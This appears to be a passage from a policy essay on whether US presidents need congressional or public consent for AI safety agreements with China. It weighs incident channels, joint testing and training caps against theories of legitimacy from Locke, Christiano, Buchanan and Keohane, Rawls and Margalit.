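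But people can only acquiesce in what they know about. The law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway sued to obtain 5,689 State Department memos explaining binding agreements to Congress between 1989 and 2017. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they judged that almost one memo in five cited legal authority that gave the agreement no plausible support.

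*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, a later paper by the same three scholars (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), describes more than three thousand such agreements, many never published before. The Defense Department identified over six thousand more after the scholars sued it. The label "non-binding" is a poor guide to an agreement's content. In 2013, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed to exchange safety information with regulators in Australia and Vietnam. The two texts barely differ, but the government treated only the agreement with Vietnam as binding.

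Congress struggles to block an agreement made by the executive alone because a president can make a non-binding promise on almost any subject, then carry it out with powers that Congress granted years earlier for other purposes. To stop this, Congress must pass a new law and probably override a veto. A president could therefore use existing export powers to reward Beijing for safety promises, even if majorities in both houses opposed the deal.

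One argument for keeping an agreement secret even after signing is that some governments would refuse a deal they had to admit to in public. Bradley and colleagues accept that publication might prevent some useful agreements. But the officials they interviewed often said agreements went unpublished because there was no procedure for publishing them, rather than because anyone wanted to hide them. An incident channel could work with public rules about what each side reports, while the reports themselves stay secret.

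In *Presidential Control over International Law*, Bradley and Goldsmith (2018) object more to hidden commitments than to presidents acting alone. They find the wider question of legitimacy hard to answer because it depends on disputed views about what presidential control is for and how well it works. They recommend much more openness about what presidents do and on what legal basis. That would help voters and Congress to object, but it would not give either a vote on the commitments.

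### Where does legitimacy come from?

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy if the people took part in making it, and output legitimacy if it solves their problems. A Senate vote on an AI training cap would give the cap input legitimacy. A crisis hotline set up without a vote would still gain output legitimacy if it prevented a war. Most governments rely on both. Voters do not set interest rates, for example, but they tolerate an independent central bank that keeps prices stable, and their legislature created the bank.

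Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, defends the consent of states as the best basis now available for international agreements. Democratic states are the only large organisations in which millions of people have a roughly equal say and can dismiss their leaders, so their consent carries some of their citizens' authority. How much it carries depends on how strongly the citizens are linked to the person who consents for them. That link is weak when a president acts alone on a matter that voters never considered.

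Christiano also limits the right to refuse, because states have a duty to help solve certain grave problems, such as global environmental catastrophe, and may not leave the work to others. Uncontrolled AI would be one of these problems if the danger is real. But the duty to help doesn't require a state to accept any particular solution. A senator could take the danger seriously and still reject the draft by Scher and colleagues because of its clause on military strikes.

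In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that state consent alone does not make an institution legitimate, since many governments do not represent their people. They require the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, live up to its stated aims, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it.

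This standard was written for permanent bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so it is too demanding for a phone line but well suited to the executive council that would run a training cap. The word "continuing" matters here because the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the research rules tighten without another vote in Congress.

### Can averting a catastrophe make up for missing consent?

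Locke gives the classic argument that an agreement can be legitimate with only the executive's consent. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he writes that a ruler may act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, a power he calls prerogative. For example, if a house is burning, someone may pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the fire.

Suppose a US president learns that two training runs, one American and one Chinese, are about to produce systems that nobody can control. Xi offers to stop his country's run if the president stops the American one the same night. Few people would want the president to wait for a committee hearing, and Locke's argument would justify an immediate halt.

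It would not justify a permanent one. Locke allows this discretion because legislatures are slow, do not always sit and cannot foresee everything, and only until the legislature can conveniently meet. Congress can meet within days. It authorised force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 three days later, with a single vote against. (Presidents then used that law for two decades, against groups that had not existed in 2001, so a quick vote can also be a careless one.)

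Locke also saw a danger in good rulers, because when people let a wise prince exceed the law, a bad successor claims the same freedom as a right. A president who halted one dangerous training run without authority would make it easier for a later president to halt a political rival's company on a pretext.

Locke also asks who is to judge whether the ruler used the power well, and he expected people to tell easily from the results. They could not do so here, because a successful halt would leave no visible result. Supporters would say it had prevented a disaster, and critics would say there had been no disaster to prevent. Experts also disagree beforehand. Scher and colleagues fear extinction, while McBride and Thierer think binding limits would do more harm than good. Output legitimacy is therefore a poor defence for a president who has skipped the vote, because nobody could check the result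 the president was claiming credit for.

Locke concludes that there is "no judge on earth" between a legislature and a ruler who decides when it meets. The US Congress, by contrast, meets whether or not the president wants it to. It could pass a law now allowing an emergency halt for, say, 30 days. The president would have to show the evidence to congressional leaders in secret, and the halt would end automatically unless both houses voted to extend it. The automatic end is important. A 1973 law gives presidents 60 days to use force without authorisation, but they have repeatedly argued that particular operations fell outside it.

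### Does it matter that the Chinese public has not consented?

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Voters don't choose the committee in competitive elections, so its approval reveals little about what Chinese people want. By the standards of Christiano or of Buchanan and Keohane, Beijing's consent carries much less weight than a democracy's.

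Congress can validly authorise what the United States promises without knowing whether the Chinese public agrees. That public's lack of a say becomes a moral problem for Americans when an agreement requires Beijing to impose burdens on its own people. An incident channel would impose almost no burden on them. A training cap would require the Chinese state to ban some research and punish those who continued it, so the United States would be asking an unelected government to imprison people under rules they had no part in making.

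Chinese citizens, who have no vote on the agreement, would also benefit from a cap on computing if it prevented a disaster. Refusing every agreement until China holds free elections would deny them that protection without giving them a vote. Their lack of a voice is a better reason to narrow Washington's demands on Beijing than to refuse an agreement. The agreement could, for instance, limit criminal penalties to managers of large computing projects, so that students who publish a paper would not face them.

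Americans do not have to approve of the Chinese government to sign an agreement with it. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "modus vivendi" for an arrangement that each side keeps only because doing so serves its interests. His standard example in *Political Liberalism* (1993) is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Wise negotiators choose terms that neither side would gain by breaking, but each state remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if circumstances change.

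A modus vivendi is a realistic aim for Washington and Beijing, but it depends on the balance of advantage, which a breakthrough in AI could upset within months. Rawls wanted something better for citizens of the same country, who should keep to fair terms even when they become strong enough to break them. A president who presented the agreement as a sign of friendship would be asking voters to consent to a friendship that does not exist.

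### Which agreements would be rotten?

Some agreements might be wrong even if both countries gained and Congress approved. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a rotten compromise as one that establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. Margalit thinks nobody should ever make such a compromise, even for peace, but that other compromises with bad governments can be justified, including some that are unjust.

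One of Margalit's examples of a rotten agreement is the Allies' agreement at Yalta in 1945 to send Soviet citizens back to Stalin, many of them against their will. Yet Margalit defends Britain's wartime alliance with Stalin against Hitler. Whether an agreement with a cruel government is rotten therefore depends mostly on what it helps that government do.

The practical question is whether an AI agreement with China would help sustain the mass detention and surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. That system comes closest to Margalit's description of an inhuman regime, though Beijing denies any abuse there. Answering the question does not require deciding whether the whole Chinese state fits that description.

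| Agreement | Margalit's test | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, or a pledge to keep people involved in military decisions | Allows it | It lowers the risk of war and gives the police nothing |
| Joint tests of whether AI can help build biological weapons | Allows it | The results do not help anyone watch or detain people |
| Joint work to make facial recognition more reliable | Forbids it if the Xinjiang police would use the results | It would improve a tool of the abuse |
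| Advanced chips in return for safety promises | Depends on who receives the chips | The same chips can run surveillance systems |
| Verified training cap | Allows it in principle | It restrains the Chinese state along with everyone else |
| A clause in the cap that returns Chinese AI researchers who have fled abroad | Forbids it if they would face persecution | It repeats the wrong done at Yalta |

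The last row is invented, but a government worried about forbidden research abroad might well ask for such a clause.

The word "maintain" can make the test too broad. A summit with an American president gives Xi prestige, which helps any government stay in power. If that counted as maintaining a regime, the test would forbid nearly all diplomacy, including the alliance that Margalit defends. The test works better if it covers only substantial help with the cruelty itself. This is also a narrower demand than human-rights linkage, because it concerns what Americans would take part in and does not require China to change.

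Margalit's ban has no exceptions, which is hard to accept if the stakes are as high as Scher and colleagues believe. If Beijing demanded the return of ten researchers in exchange for a cap that would save humanity, Margalit would refuse, and many people would think that monstrous. But negotiators would rarely face such a stark choice, because they could reject that clause and keep negotiating the rest, and an absolute rule would help them do so.

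### When does a president owe the country a vote?

The Australian and Vietnamese agreements show that an agreement's legal form is a poor guide to whether it needs a vote. Its substance is a better guide. The case for a vote is stronger the more an agreement binds private citizens, the more it could burden them and the harder it would be to undo. Citizens of a democracy expect a say in the laws they must obey and the burdens they must carry. Reversibility matters because voters can use a later election to correct a mistake only if it can still be undone.

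| Model | Whom it binds | Possible cost | How hard to undo | What the president owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Incident channel | Officials, unless companies must report | Small, apart from leaked secrets | Easy | Published rules and a report to Congress |
| B. Human-involvement pledge | The armed forces | Possibly large in a war | Harder once forces build weapons around it | A written text and committee review; a vote if it rules out major weapons |
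| C. Joint safety testing | Volunteers, or companies if the law compels them | Dangerous knowledge could spread | Impossible for what the rival has learned | A draft for public comment and private briefings; a vote if it compels companies or shares dangerous knowledge |
| D. Verified training cap | Companies, researchers and owners of chips | Very large | Hard, if the country loses its lead | A vote of both houses, and another before any major tightening |

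The test and the law sometimes give different answers. A president acting alone can lawfully announce a broad Model B pledge, but if the pledge disabled automatic missile defences, sailors could die, so the legislature should vote on it. The Shenzhen pledge falls short earlier, because there is no agreed text to review. Model C would cost little, but nobody could take back a dangerous technique once the other side had learned it.

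Public comment is a useful compromise. When an American agency writes a domestic regulation, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and face review in court, but the law exempts foreign affairs. Hathaway would extend a similar procedure to agreements that presidents now make alone. For Model C, biologists and AI companies could then point out risks that the negotiators missed. The most sensitive details would still have to stay in closed briefings.

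One could fairly object that the table lists only the downsides of acting. If the race is as dangerous as some fear, having no agreement is the choice that can't be undone. That supports holding the vote quickly rather than skipping it. Congress could commit in advance to voting by a fixed date, as it has done for trade agreements.

A supermajority rule is harder to defend. The 34 senators needed to defeat a treaty could all come from the 17 least populous states, which by the 2020 census contain about 7 percent of Americans. This is an extreme case, because those states differ too much politically to vote as a bloc. Still, a small minority could deny an agreement's protection to the whole country, and to billions of foreigners who have no vote. Hamilton wrote that rules requiring more than a majority tend to "subject the sense of the majority to that of the minority", though he accepted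 two-thirds of the senators present as a reasonable limit.

Nixon, of the Cato Institute, defends the high threshold by arguing that it keeps American commitments few and meaningful. That is a reason for caution about alliances and wars, but it is less convincing when the commitment is meant to prevent a disaster, since delay may then be the greater risk.

A better reply draws on Madison, who described the two-thirds rule as a substitute for the consent of the House, which could not conveniently take part in making treaties. If the House does take part, there is less need for the substitute. Ordinary majorities in both houses could approve a training cap, and they would represent the public at least as well as 67 senators. So the objection counts against the two-thirds rule but not against holding a vote. The Senate's 60-vote hurdle would still give a minority considerable power, but senators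 can waive that hurdle for a particular kind of bill.

If both houses also examined the evidence and rejected the cap, even a president certain of the danger would have no right to impose it by other means, though the country might be making a terrible mistake. The president could still keep the incident channel open, halt the government's own training runs and return to Congress with better evidence.
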